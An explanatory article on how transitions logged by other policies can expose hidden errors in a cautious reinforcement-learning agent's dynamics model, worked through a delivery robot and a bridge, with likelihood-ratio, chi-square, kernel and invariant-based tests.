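# Testing a learned dynamics model with data logged by other policies

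## Why a cautious agent's own data can leave model errors hidden

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Some agents use a dynamics model, a function that takes the current state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent fits the model to past experience and then plans with it, which lets it evaluate behaviour it has never tried. But a model can fit all of the agent's experience and still be badly wrong about something the agent has never done. This is a particular risk for cautious agents, because they avoid whatever looks dangerous under their models and so collect no data there. Other people or machines may have been in those situations and recorded what happened. Whether their records can expose the agent's errors depends partly on statistics and partly on which situations the records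 cover.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing earlier moments would not improve a prediction of the next state. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, from what the agent observes. A policy's *occupancy* of a state-action pair is the share of time it spends in that pair when run in the true environment. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that came next, and a *log* is a record of transitions. The *logging policy* is the policy, human or machine, whose actions produced the log. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) describes the usual learning problem with such data, in which an agent receives a fixed log that includes rewards and must find a good policy without further contact with the environment. Engineers use this approach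 where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in health care or robotics. Checking a dynamics model does not require the rewards, because the model predicts only next states.

### Planning against the worst model

A policy has a *value* under each dynamics model: the total reward it would collect on average if that model were true, usually with later rewards counted for less. Write $V_P^{\pi}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under model $P$. A pessimistic agent does not commit itself to one model. It keeps an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{M}$ of models that it treats as possible, and it picks

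$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}} V_P^{\pi}.$$

The cautious agent evaluates each policy under the model in the set where that policy does worst, then chooses the policy with the best result.

Uehara and Sun build the set from a class of candidate models. They find the candidate that makes the log most probable, then keep every candidate whose predictions are close to that best fit's, on average over the logged states and actions. (One of their measures of closeness is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.) The log therefore narrows the set only where it has records. Elsewhere, the spread of the set is roughly whatever the original class allowed. If every model in the class predicts bad outcomes in some unvisited place, every model in the set will too, even though no data supports that prediction.

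The guarantee for this kind of planning rests on *realizability*, the assumption that the set contains the true dynamics $P^\star$. Under this assumption, the minimum value over the set cannot exceed the value under $P^\star$ for any policy, so the agent never overestimates a policy's expected return. From this, Uehara and Sun prove that, given enough data, the agent does almost as well as any other policy if the log covers the states and actions that policy visits. The concentrability coefficient measures this coverage. If $P^\star$ lies outside the set, which is called *misspecification*, that minimum can exceed the value under $P^\star$, and the proof no longer applies.

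Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, develop a Bayesian version for AI safety, aiming for an agent that avoids failures nobody thought to specify. Their agent ranks models by their probability given the evidence so far, takes models from the top until together they hold, say, 95 per cent of the total probability, and plans against the worst of those. They too assume that the class contains the true model. They make this assumption more plausible by allowing an enormous class, for instance every random environment that a computer program can approximate in a certain sense, and they accept that exact planning with it is intractable. A robot running on real hardware will use a far smaller class, which is unlikely to contain the exact true model.

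Cohen and Hutter also remark that older work on robust planning assumes approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere. To have that knowledge, someone must already have observed every failure state that the robust policy is meant to avoid.

### Identical data from different environments

Suppose two environments, $P$ and $P'$, start in the same way and agree on the next-state probabilities at every state and action that the agent's policy reaches. Elsewhere they differ as much as one likes. The probability of a history $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots$ under policy $\pi$ in the first environment is

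$$\mu(s_1)\prod_{h} \pi(a_h \mid \text{history so far})\; P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, write it in essentially this form. Any history that can actually occur passes only through states and actions that the policy reaches, and at those each factor of $P$ equals the matching factor of $P'$. The other factors do not involve the dynamics at all. So the two products are equal, history by history, and the agent's data have the same distribution in both environments.

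A statistical test depends only on the data, so it will select $P$ exactly as often when $P'$ is true as when $P$ is true. A better analysis or a longer run won't change that. Since $\pi$ may depend on the whole history, this also holds for agents that learn as they go, provided they never reach the place where the environments differ.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also prove a version with numbers in it. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how readily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another, which is zero exactly when the two are the same. Leaving out some indices, and provided that no transition possible under $P$ is impossible under $P'$, the divergence between the two streams of data is

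$$\sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}[N(s,a)]\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each visit buys a fixed amount of evidence, and no visits buy none. The formula also deals with agents that *almost* never go somewhere. A policy that tries a risky action once in ten thousand trips gathers evidence about it ten thousand times more slowly than a policy that tries it on every trip.

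### The bridge

A delivery robot can take a long way round, worth 5, or a bridge, worth 10 if it crosses and −100 if it slips. If the slip probability is $p$, the bridge's expected value is $10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$, which beats the long way only when $p$ is below 1/22, or about 0.045. Every model in the robot's uncertainty set has $p$ between 0.10 and 0.30, perhaps because the set came from a simulator with too little friction. The bridge is then worth −1 at best and −23 at worst. Under the pessimistic rule, the robot compares −23 with 5 and takes the long way. The true $p$ is 0.02, so the bridge is actually worth 7.8.

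After a thousand trips, all by the long way, the robot has missed out on 2,800 units of reward. Every trip in its log is consistent with the model, so anyone who audited the model against that log would find no errors. A world with $p = 0.02$ and a world with $p = 0.10$ differ only at the bridge, where the robot's occupancy is zero, so the sum above is also zero.

With this particular set, an optimist would stay off the bridge too, because even the most favourable model values crossing at −1, so pessimism is not solely to blame. If the set is widened so that $p$ runs from 0.01 to 0.30, it includes the true value. An optimist would then cross, because the best case is worth 8.9, and start to learn. A pessimist would still stay put, because the worst case is −23, but that worst case is a correct lower bound, and the set still contains models in which the bridge is good. The narrow set excludes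 the true value, and nothing the robot does will reveal this. Records of another agent's crossings could help in both cases, by shrinking the wide set or, with a simple count of slips, by refuting the narrow one.

In the bridge example, every model in the robot's set matches the truth on the long way, so the robot never comes to doubt the set. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, analyse a decision maker who learns by Bayes' rule and dislikes not knowing which probabilities apply. The decision maker's beliefs and actions both settle down with probability one if at least one model matches the truth in whatever the chosen actions reveal, even if no model is fully correct. The decision maker ends up sure about the tested actions and unsure about the rest, a state the paper calls a "certainty trap". The robot more than meets the condition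 for this result, since all its models match what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, study agents whose models are all wrong even about situations they regularly encounter, such as a monopolist who falsely believes that today's demand does not depend on the past. Such an agent can settle on whichever model best fits the data that its own behaviour produces. A poor fit could at least warn that agent of a model error, but the robot gets no such warning on the long way.

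The robot might still learn something about the bridge from taking the long way, if the models link the two. Suppose the long way includes a wet boardwalk, and every model in the class uses a single friction coefficient for all wet wood, including the bridge. Then each step on the boardwalk is also evidence about the bridge, and the two environments above now differ somewhere the robot goes.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes exactly when links of this kind are enough in a simpler problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, always taking the option that looks best on its data so far and never experimenting. It knows that the true reward function is one of finitely many candidates. Its average loss per round goes to zero, whatever data it starts with, if and only if knowing the exact average reward of any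 inferior option would be enough to rule out every candidate in which that option is best. Two options whose average rewards add up to a known number meet this condition. When the condition fails, the candidates include a "decoy", a false reward function whose best option is actually inferior but has exactly the average reward the function predicts. A learner that starts with one sample of each option then has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing that inferior option forever.

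Structure often cannot replace exploration. Slivkins and colleagues find that the learner fails on almost all instances of several standard problems, including the one in which average reward is a linear function of an option's features. It does better when circumstances vary a lot from round to round and the reward has a simple parametric form. These results assume that the true model is among those the learner considers. A link between two places is itself a modelling assumption, and a false one makes things worse. If the bridge is steel with a non-slip coating but the robot's model assumes it is as slippery as the boardwalk, every trip along the boardwalk makes the robot more confident in a wrong estimate for the bridge.

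The same pattern appears in game theory. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) describe an equilibrium in which each player does the best they can given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. Their beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be false, and repeating the game never corrects them. (Nash equilibrium requires those beliefs to be correct too.) In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) add players who are averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities apply. They prove that if players can observe their own payoffs, greater aversion never removes an equilibrium and can add new ones. At the extreme, the players follow the pessimistic rule. In the paper's opening example, a player can take a sure payoff slightly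 above 1 or enter one of two guessing games, a small one that pays 1 or 2 and a big one that pays 0 or 4. A player with no aversion to ambiguity values the big game at 2 or more and, in equilibrium, always plays it. A player who looks only at worst cases compares the 0 in the big game and the 1 in the small one with the sure payoff, and takes the sure payoff. That player learns nothing about how the opponents guess, and so can go on avoiding the big game forever.

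### Errors of gloom and errors of optimism

The robot's error is pessimistic, and it makes the robot forgo value. Models can also be too optimistic, and those errors seem at first to be easier to correct. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, make this comparison for economic policy. A government that wrongly expects a new policy to work well will adopt it, see the bad results and eventually drop it, whereas one that wrongly expects the policy to work badly will never adopt it and so never discover the mistake.

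They test this with a simulated agent that chooses between a familiar option worth 0 and a new one that yields +1 or −1. They measure the share of time the agent spends on the better option, counting later periods for less. When the agent expects −0.5 from a new option that averages +0.5, the share is zero, both for an impatient agent (discount factor 0.5) and for a fairly patient one (0.9). When it expects +0.5 and the true average is −0.5, the shares are 0.061 and 0.475. A patient agent can overcome milder pessimism, since expecting −0.2 when the true average is +0.2 gives a share of 0.506 for the patient agent but still zero for the impatient one. These agents maximise expected reward and will give up some immediate reward for information when they expect it to be worth it. A planner that ranks policies by their worst case has less reason to experiment, and the robot with the narrow set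 has none, since no model in the set makes the bridge worth trying.

The argument that overly optimistic errors get corrected, however, holds only if the agent acts on them. An agent may avoid a place for some unrelated reason while its model of that place is far too favourable, and the error then stays hidden until the task changes.

In a variant of the example, every model in the robot's set has $p$ between 0.01 and 0.03, the true value is 0.20, and for a year all the deliveries go to addresses on the near side of the river. The robot never crosses, so its log still contains no slips. Then the first order comes in from the far side, with the usual choice between the bridge and a long way round. The worst model in the set values the bridge at 6.7, which is more than the 5 for the long way round, so the pessimistic rule chooses the bridge. The bridge is really worth −12. Repeated crossings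 will eventually produce the correction that Fudenberg and Levine describe, but about one crossing in five will end in a slip, at −100 each.

An error that makes the model too optimistic is more worrying than one that makes it too pessimistic. The pessimistic error loses 2.8 on every trip, and someone may become impatient with the slow robot and investigate. The optimistic error does no harm until it causes a large loss. The agent's pessimism doesn't protect against this, because it covers only the models in the agent's set.

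Occasional departures from the usual policy do not always reveal the error either. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that attract foreign investment by granting monopolies. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other, leaving the refusing country with nothing. From these accurate observations, econometricians wrongly conclude that monopolies are essential. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay in both, and welfare in each would be 4, compared with an average of 3.3 under monopoly.

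### Where outside data come from

The most direct remedy would be to make the robot cross the bridge. Fifty crossings would produce about one slip if $p$ is 0.02. An operator who trusts the robot's models would expect five to fifteen slips and would reasonably refuse to allow the crossings.

Cohen and Hutter let their agent call on a mentor, who then chooses the action for it, so the experience comes from someone else's judgement. The agent calls when, under a model sampled from its beliefs, the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case. If the robot believed only in its narrow set of models, it would never ask at the bridge, because under every model in the set a crossing is worth −1 or less and the long way is worth 5. Since the agent uses its own models to decide when to ask, errors in those models can keep it from asking.

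Data that do not depend on the agent's choices do not have this weakness. Battigalli and colleagues prove that every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in games where players observe their payoffs and a player's own strategy does not affect what they can infer about the others afterwards. In these games, false beliefs cannot keep a player in equilibrium with a strategy that is worse than an available alternative. No real log gives an agent feedback that complete, but any log from a different policy brings it closer. Such logs come from three main sources.

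Demonstrations are records of people doing the task by remote control, by guiding a machine's arm, or in front of a camera. They usually include sensor readings and the person's actions, but seldom a reward. Video often lacks the actions, and then it cannot directly test a model whose predictions depend on them. For the bridge, a demonstration might be a recording of a technician steering the robot across by hand for an afternoon.

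Logs of earlier policies tend to be the most complete. Last year's software, for example, ran on the same robot with the same sensors and probably stored state, action, reward and next state in a format the new software can read. Some systems also store the probability with which the old policy chose each action, which is important for reweighting the records.

Logs of other agents are the most varied. Another company's robot may cross the same bridge every day, but its wheels and weight are different, so its "half speed ahead" is a different action. Whoever kept the log had their own purposes, and may have recorded faults and delivery times but not the surface conditions that the dynamics model needs as part of the state. The log usually also lacks the probabilities with which the robot chose its actions, and someone has to translate its states and actions before any record can be used to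 test the model.

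## How logged transitions can refute a dynamics model

Suppose a technician steers the delivery robot across the bridge by remote control, and a recorder logs each crossing. Once the robot is on the bridge, its chance of slipping depends only on the bridge and the robot, not on why the technician chose to cross. Each logged crossing is therefore a sample from the true distribution of outcomes, and it is fair evidence about an agent's models even if that agent would never have crossed.

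The same holds for any log in which the recorded state is complete. Given the state and the action, the next state is a draw from the true dynamics, whoever chose the action. Uehara and Sun assume data of this kind. In *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025) let each action depend on everything recorded up to that moment, so their results cover logs from people who change their habits and from software that was still learning. The argument fails if something unrecorded influenced both the action and the next state.

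The probability of a whole history is a product of policy factors and dynamics factors. Divide its probability under a model $Q$ by its probability under a model $P$, and the policy factors cancel, because they are the same in both:

$$\Lambda = \prod_h \frac{Q(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}{P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}.$$

A tester can compare two models without knowing how the logging policy chose its actions. Reweighting the logged data matters only for other questions, such as how accurately a model predicts, on average, along a different policy's trajectories.

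The logging policy controls how much evidence there is about each state-action pair. Su and colleagues study the simplest estimate of a transition probability, the share of visits to a state-action pair that led to a given next state. They scale its error by the square root of the number of visits, and the limiting distribution of the scaled error does not depend on the logging policy. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, derive error bounds for a similar estimate. Those bounds depend on the policy through its mixing, roughly how quickly the influence of the logged process's past fades.

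### A bet against the robot's models

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, give a test that needs few assumptions and works like a bet. Applied to a log, it goes like this:

1. Divide the log into two parts, keeping each trajectory whole.
2. Use the first part to fit a rival model $Q$, by any method.
3. On the second part, add up the log-probabilities that $Q$ gives to the recorded next states. Do the same for every model in the agent's uncertainty set, and keep the one with the highest total.
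4. Subtract that total from the rival's and exponentiate, which gives a likelihood ratio. Reject the whole set if the ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate one is willing to accept. For 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

The split stops the rival from scoring well by memorising noise. The tester must also fix the uncertainty set before looking at the second part, which is easy when the log comes from someone else and the agent has never trained on it.

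To see why the threshold works, suppose some model $P$ in the set is the truth. Whatever state and action come up next, the average of the next factor in the ratio is

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{Q(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,a)} \le \sum_{s'} Q(s'\mid s,a) = 1.$$

The ratio of $Q$ to $P$ starts at 1, and each logged transition multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 given everything before it. The ratio's average therefore stays at most 1, however long the log is. Since the ratio is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20. In step 3 the rival has to beat the best-fitting model in the set, which scores at least as well as $P$, so false alarms can only become rarer. Wasserman and colleagues state the result for independent observations, but the argument needs only the condition on the factors, so it also applies to logged transitions.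 They also describe a sequential version, in which the tester may check the ratio after every record and stop as soon as it passes the threshold.

On the bridge, every model in the robot's set has a slip probability between 0.10 and 0.30, and the true probability is 0.02. Suppose we choose 0.02 as the rival based on the technician's afternoon of crossings, and the test data come from last year's software. Against 0.10, the nearest model in the set, each safe crossing multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each slip divides it by 5. The average factor would be exactly 1 if the slip probability were 0.10, and below 1 if it were higher, because slips would be more common, so the same bet is valid against every model in the set.

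With a true slip probability of 0.02, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

$$0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10} + 0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.90} \approx 0.051$$

nats per crossing (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two slip distributions. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, the bet takes about 58 crossings. Luck shifts the number: 36 crossings are enough if nobody slips, while a log with two slips needs 75. If the drivers crossed in 2 per cent of episodes, 58 crossings means about 2,900 episodes. If they crossed in half of them, about 120 episodes would do. The false-alarm guarantee is the same in both cases.

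The bet needs more data than some other tests. With one slip on record, a binomial test rejects a slip probability of 0.10 at the 5 per cent level after 46 crossings, while the bet needs 56. But the binomial test requires fixing the number of crossings in advance, and the bet does not. The gap may be larger for complicated models. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) notes that the split test has a guaranteed false-alarm rate in finite samples, but that its power may not be competitive.

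The rival needn't be very accurate. One that sets the slip probability at 0.05 would also work, after about 77 crossings. Setting it at zero is a mistake, because the first slip would then send the ratio to zero permanently. A naive fit gives zero when the first part of the log contains no slips, so it is safer to move the estimate slightly above zero.

Overly optimistic models can be quicker to refute. In the variant where the robot's models put the slip probability between 0.01 and 0.03 and the truth is 0.20, a bet on 0.20 grows by 0.225 nats per crossing on average and reaches the threshold after about 13 crossings. Two slips in the first six crossings are enough to reach it. At the 2 per cent rate, collecting this data takes a few hundred episodes driven by another policy, and the robot itself doesn't have to slip.

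### Scores that favour the wrong model

Many engineers use a simpler score than log-likelihood. They draw a next state from the model and measure its distance from the recorded one. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score is biased when the environment is random. In the bridge example, suppose a disagreement between the predicted and recorded outcomes counts as a distance of 1. The true model, which predicts a slip 2 per cent of the time, disagrees with the record in 3.9 per cent of crossings, because its random slips rarely coincide with the real ones. A model in which the robot never slips disagrees in only 2 per cent, so it gets the better score even though it rules out the rare accidents that a safety test needs to account for.

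Liu and colleagues tried the distance score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They made sets of 15 candidate simulators that differed in gravity or in the amount of random noise, and drew 3,200 logged transitions from one of the simulators. The distance score did badly when the true environment was very noisy, as the theory predicts.

Log-likelihood avoids the bias, but a model scores minus infinity if it gives probability zero to something that then happens. This is reasonable only if the sensors are reliable. The larger problem, as Liu and colleagues note, is that most complex simulators produce next states without giving their probabilities.

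*Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026), a paper on when to hold buses back at stops, uses a method that works for such simulators. It trains one classifier to tell logged records from simulated ones using the state, action, next state and elapsed time, and another using only the state and action. With equal numbers of logged and simulated records, the first classifier's log-odds estimate how much more common a whole record is in the log than in the simulator. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds removes the part due to differences in how often the state and action occur. The result estimates $\log P_{\text{log}}/P_{\text{sim}}$, the discrepancy in the dynamics alone. The paper holds out whole trajectories for validation because neighbouring rows of a log resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies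 of the test data in the training set.

These estimates depend on how well the classifiers generalise, so they have no guaranteed error rate. A paired version of the test has one if the simulator can start from any logged state. For each logged state and action, the test draws one next state from the simulator, shuffles it with the recorded one, and uses a classifier trained on other data to predict which is real. If the simulator is correct, the two are interchangeable and the classifier is right half the time, whichever policy chose the actions. If the simulator's slip probability is 0.10, the two outcomes would differ in about 12 per cent of crossings, and the safe outcome would be the real one in 84 per cent of those.

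### An uncertainty set that cannot become empty

Uehara and Sun also build a version of their uncertainty set directly from likelihoods. It contains every model in the class $\mathcal{M}$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\ln P(s'\mid s,a)] \;\ge\; \max_{P'\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\ln P'(s'\mid s,a)] - \zeta,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the log and $\zeta$ is a tolerance that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a log of $n$ transitions and a finite class. The best-fitting model always passes this test, because the test compares models only with the best fit. The set can therefore never become empty, even if every model in the class is hopeless.

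Suppose the robot receives 10,000 recorded crossings with 200 slips, and its model class allows only slip probabilities from 0.10 to 0.30. The best fit is 0.10. A model with 0.11 has a log-likelihood about 90 nats lower over the whole log, so any ordinary tolerance excludes it. The remaining set covers only a narrow range from 0.10 upward. The worst-case value of crossing rises from −23 to about −1, which is still below the long way round's value of 5, so the robot stays off the bridge. The data have made the robot more certain of a wrong slip probability, and the procedure has not flagged the error.

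Uehara and Sun's proof assumes that the true model is in the class, so this is not a flaw in the proof. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) examines likelihood-ratio sets when the true model is outside the class. The natural target is then the model in the class closest to the truth, but the sets can exclude that model. In one example, an event has a tiny but positive probability, and the class contains only two models: the event never happens, or it happens half the time. The second model is closer in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though it greatly overstates the probability, because the first gives a possible event zero probability, which makes its divergence infinite. A sample of ordinary size usually contains no such event, so the set keeps the first model and drops the second. The paper recommends targeting the closest model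 under more stable measures of distance.

Choosing among models by their scores has the same limitation, since some model always comes first. That model may be poor even compared with the other candidates. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that, given 150 learned dynamics models, two existing offline selection methods could lead to far less reward than the best choice. Liu and colleagues prove guarantees for better selection rules, again assuming that the true dynamics are among the candidates. When they made the true dynamics less like the candidates in the Hopper experiments, the errors of all the methods grew in much the same way.

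A likelihood ratio can reveal misspecification if the rival comes from outside the class. A rival from inside can't rule out the whole class, because its ratio against itself is exactly 1. The general version of the test by Wasserman and colleagues requires no relationship between the rival and the models under test, so the rival can be a flexible neural network or a simple table of counts. But someone has to supply it, and if everyone who builds rivals believes that wet bridges are slippery, no rival will predict 0.02.

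### Tests that need no rival

An absolute test asks whether the data look like typical output of the model. With finitely many states and actions, Su and colleagues show that the classical chi-square test works on logged data, even when the logging policy depends on the past. For each state-action pair, the tester computes

$$\sum_{s'} \frac{\big(N_{s,a,s'} - N_{s,a}\,P(s'\mid s,a)\big)^2}{N_{s,a}\,P(s'\mid s,a)},$$

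where $N_{s,a}$ counts the visits to the pair and $N_{s,a,s'}$ counts those that led to $s'$. If the model is right and the pair has many visits, this follows a chi-square distribution. With 100 crossings and 2 slips, a model that expected 10 slips gets a statistic of 7.1, well above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84. Models that expected more slips do even worse, so the whole set fails. With 50 crossings and 1 slip, the statistic for 0.10 is 3.6 and that model survives.

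The theorem requires every pair to keep being visited, although the visits may become steadily rarer. Su and colleagues also show that if the logging policy abandons an action so quickly that its expected number of tries stays finite even in an endless log, then in some environments no estimator converges to the truth, however slowly.

Another absolute check is calibration. The tester collects all the logged steps at which the model predicted a slip with probability 0.10 and counts the slips. In 1,000 such steps there should be 100, give or take 20. This works for any simple event defined on the next state, and it needs no theory beyond the binomial distribution. But a poor model can easily pass. If half of the bridges have a slip probability of 0.02 and the other half 0.18, a model that predicts 0.10 for all of them is calibrated overall, so the tester has to group the records by place as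 well as by prediction.

When states are continuous, a log almost never contains the same state twice, so outcomes cannot be counted state by state. *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels* (Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf, 2020) instead pools records with similar inputs. Its test uses the gradient of the model's log-density with respect to the outcome. If the model is right, a certain combination of this gradient with any smooth test function averages to zero at every input. The test computes such combinations for all pairs of records and averages them, giving more weight to pairs with similar inputs. An average far from zero means that the model errs in the same way at neighbouring inputs. The threshold for rejecting the model comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation with random weights on the records.

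For a dynamics model, the input is the state and action, and the outcome is the next state. The null hypothesis is that the model matches the truth at almost every input that the data distribution reaches. The test works for any data distribution, so the logs can come from unknown policies, but a pass gives no information about the model's accuracy at inputs missing from the log. The tester must fix all the model's parameters beforehand. The theory also assumes that records are independent, but consecutive transitions are not.

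Jitkrittum and colleagues also offer a version that finds where the model fails. It uses part of the data (30 per cent in their experiments) to search for the inputs at which a discrepancy would be easiest to detect, and runs the test on the rest. This version was good at catching a model that was wrong only around one point, where it predicted far too much noise. A dynamics model that is accurate on pavements but wrong on one bridge is more like this case. The version without a search was better at catching a small error spread over the whole range, caused by a missing quadratic term.

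Testers may also want to test a whole family of models, whatever its parameter values. *A New Approach to Goodness of Fit for Ergodic Markov Processes* (2026) does this for processes without actions. It estimates the parameters, averages the fitted model's next-state densities over the observed states, and compares this average with the long-run distribution that the fitted model implies. This test doesn't directly apply to logs with actions, because the long-run distribution also depends on the logging policy. The hypothesis would have to include that policy, and a rejection could then be due to either the model family or the assumed policy.

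All these tests assume that the recorded state is complete, which can be partly checked using the logged data. If earlier states help predict the next one even when the current state is known, the recorded state is missing relevant information. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes hypothesis tests for this. Adding a few past observations to the state is sometimes enough, but some problems need methods designed for partly hidden states.

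### Testing many places at once

Testing many state-action pairs, rather than the bridge alone, produces more false alarms. If a tester examines 400 pairs separately at the 5 per cent level, even a perfect model would fail about 20 of the tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for the likelihood ratio from 20 to 8,000. The number of transitions required grows only with the logarithm of this threshold, so testing the model at the bridge now takes about 175 crossings instead of 58.

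Su and colleagues show that their chi-square statistics are nearly independent across pairs in large samples, so the tester can also sum them. The sum is usually poor at detecting a local error. With 400 pairs of two outcomes each, it averages 400 for a correct model, and the 5 per cent threshold is about 448. The bridge's statistic of 7.1 adds only roughly 6 to the expected total, which is small compared with the sum's random variation. The sum is useful when a model is slightly wrong everywhere.

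Average prediction error also hides the model's error at the bridge. If each episode has 50 steps and one episode in 50 includes a crossing, only one transition in 2,500 is a crossing. The error there lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.00002 nats per transition, which is too small to notice on a validation curve.

### Physical constraints in logs without actions

The tests so far need the driver's actions, which video often lacks, but some predictions hold whatever the action is. For example, the links of a robot arm keep their length, and if a sensor reports the cosine and sine of an angle, their squares add up to 1.

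Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, use such relations to find faults in simulators. They start with polynomial equations that the correct system satisfies, together with conserved quantities such as energy. For each equation, they measure how badly the states violate it in 32 consecutive blocks from a reference system and 32 from the system under test. They then use a rank test, with a Bonferroni correction across equations, to check whether the violations are larger in the system under test and identify which constraint failed.

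The screening was tested on 15 faults, such as a wrong mass or two swapped sensor readings, planted in simulations of Reacher, a robot arm, and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Without measurement noise, it found all 15 and identified the broken constraint each time, with no false alarms on two healthy systems. With a little noise, a variant that compares whole trajectories found and located 12. General tests for a difference between two sets of states raised a false alarm on a healthy Acrobot that differed only in its random seed, because a new seed leads to different states. Such tests would constantly raise false alarms for the same reason on data logged by unfamiliar policies.

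The reference equations appear to explain most of the success in locating faults, because a standard test given the same measured violations located 14 of the 15. The experimenters also found that blocks cut from one trajectory are not independent, which raised the false-alarm rate above its nominal level on Acrobot. Comparing whole trajectories fixed this.

One can test a learned dynamics model by checking the constraints it implies against the logged states. If the log lacks action labels, only constraints that hold under every action are safe to use. This rules out conservation of energy, because a motor adds energy. Passing is weak evidence for the model, since satisfying the constraints is necessary but not sufficient for correct dynamics. The screening couldn't find the robot's error, because slip probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 allow exactly the same states and differ only in how often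 each state occurs. When the log includes actions, one-step prediction looks like the better guide. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained 84 neural-network models of Acrobot. Among those trained without a physics penalty, accuracy over long simulated runs had a rank correlation of 0.93 with one-step validation error and 0.77 with constraint violations.

### What a rejection or a pass allows one to conclude

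If the log is sound, a rejection shows that the model class doesn't contain the true dynamics. The agent then needs a wider class, because even the best model in the current one is wrong, and more data from the same source won't fix that. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) splits a model's prediction error into a part that shrinks as the data grow and a part, the modelling error, that remains as long as the class is too narrow.

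Refuting an agent's set of models does not show that the rival model is right, or that the agent should change its behaviour. After 58 crossings with one slip, the likelihood ratio has passed 20 and the robot's set is refuted. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slip probability runs from about 0.0004 to 0.092, and crossing is the better choice only below about 0.045. A pessimistic robot that widened its class to include everything in this interval would still take the long way, which would be reasonable on this evidence. Refuting the break-even value itself takes far more data than the 58 crossings that refuted the robot's set, since a bet on 0.02 needs about 320 crossings, or 16,000 episodes at the 2 per cent crossing rate.

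Large logs have the reverse problem, because they refute models for trivial errors. If the true slip probability is 0.020 and a model has 0.021, about 120,000 crossings will reveal the error, though it changes the value of a crossing by only 0.11. The tester therefore wants to know how large the error is as well as whether there is one.

The obvious measure is the total variation distance between the model and the truth. Ross and Bagnell use twice this quantity, the $L_1$ distance, and note that nobody can compute it from sampled transitions, since the log contains draws from the true distribution and not the distribution itself. They bound it instead by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over the data:

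$$\epsilon_{L_1} \le \sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Maximising the log-likelihood minimises the model's divergence from the true dynamics. But the divergence also depends on the average log-probability under the true dynamics, which is unknown, so it can't be calculated from the model's log-likelihood alone. Comparing the model with a rival can still give a lower bound. If the rival's average log-likelihood on fresh data is higher by 0.05 nats per record, the model's divergence is at least 0.05 nats, apart from sampling error, because the rival's divergence cannot be negative.

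An upper limit requires repeated visits or an assumption that nearby states behave alike. For finitely many states and actions, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives a formula that holds for every state-action pair at once. With high probability, the true next-state distribution lies within an $L_1$ distance of

$$\min\left\{2,\ \sqrt{2L/N}\right\}$$

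of the observed frequencies, where $N$ is the number of visits and $L$ grows with the number of states and, logarithmically, with the number of pairs under test. A model further away than this is refuted. For a model that passes, the error at that pair is at most its distance from the observed frequencies plus the radius.

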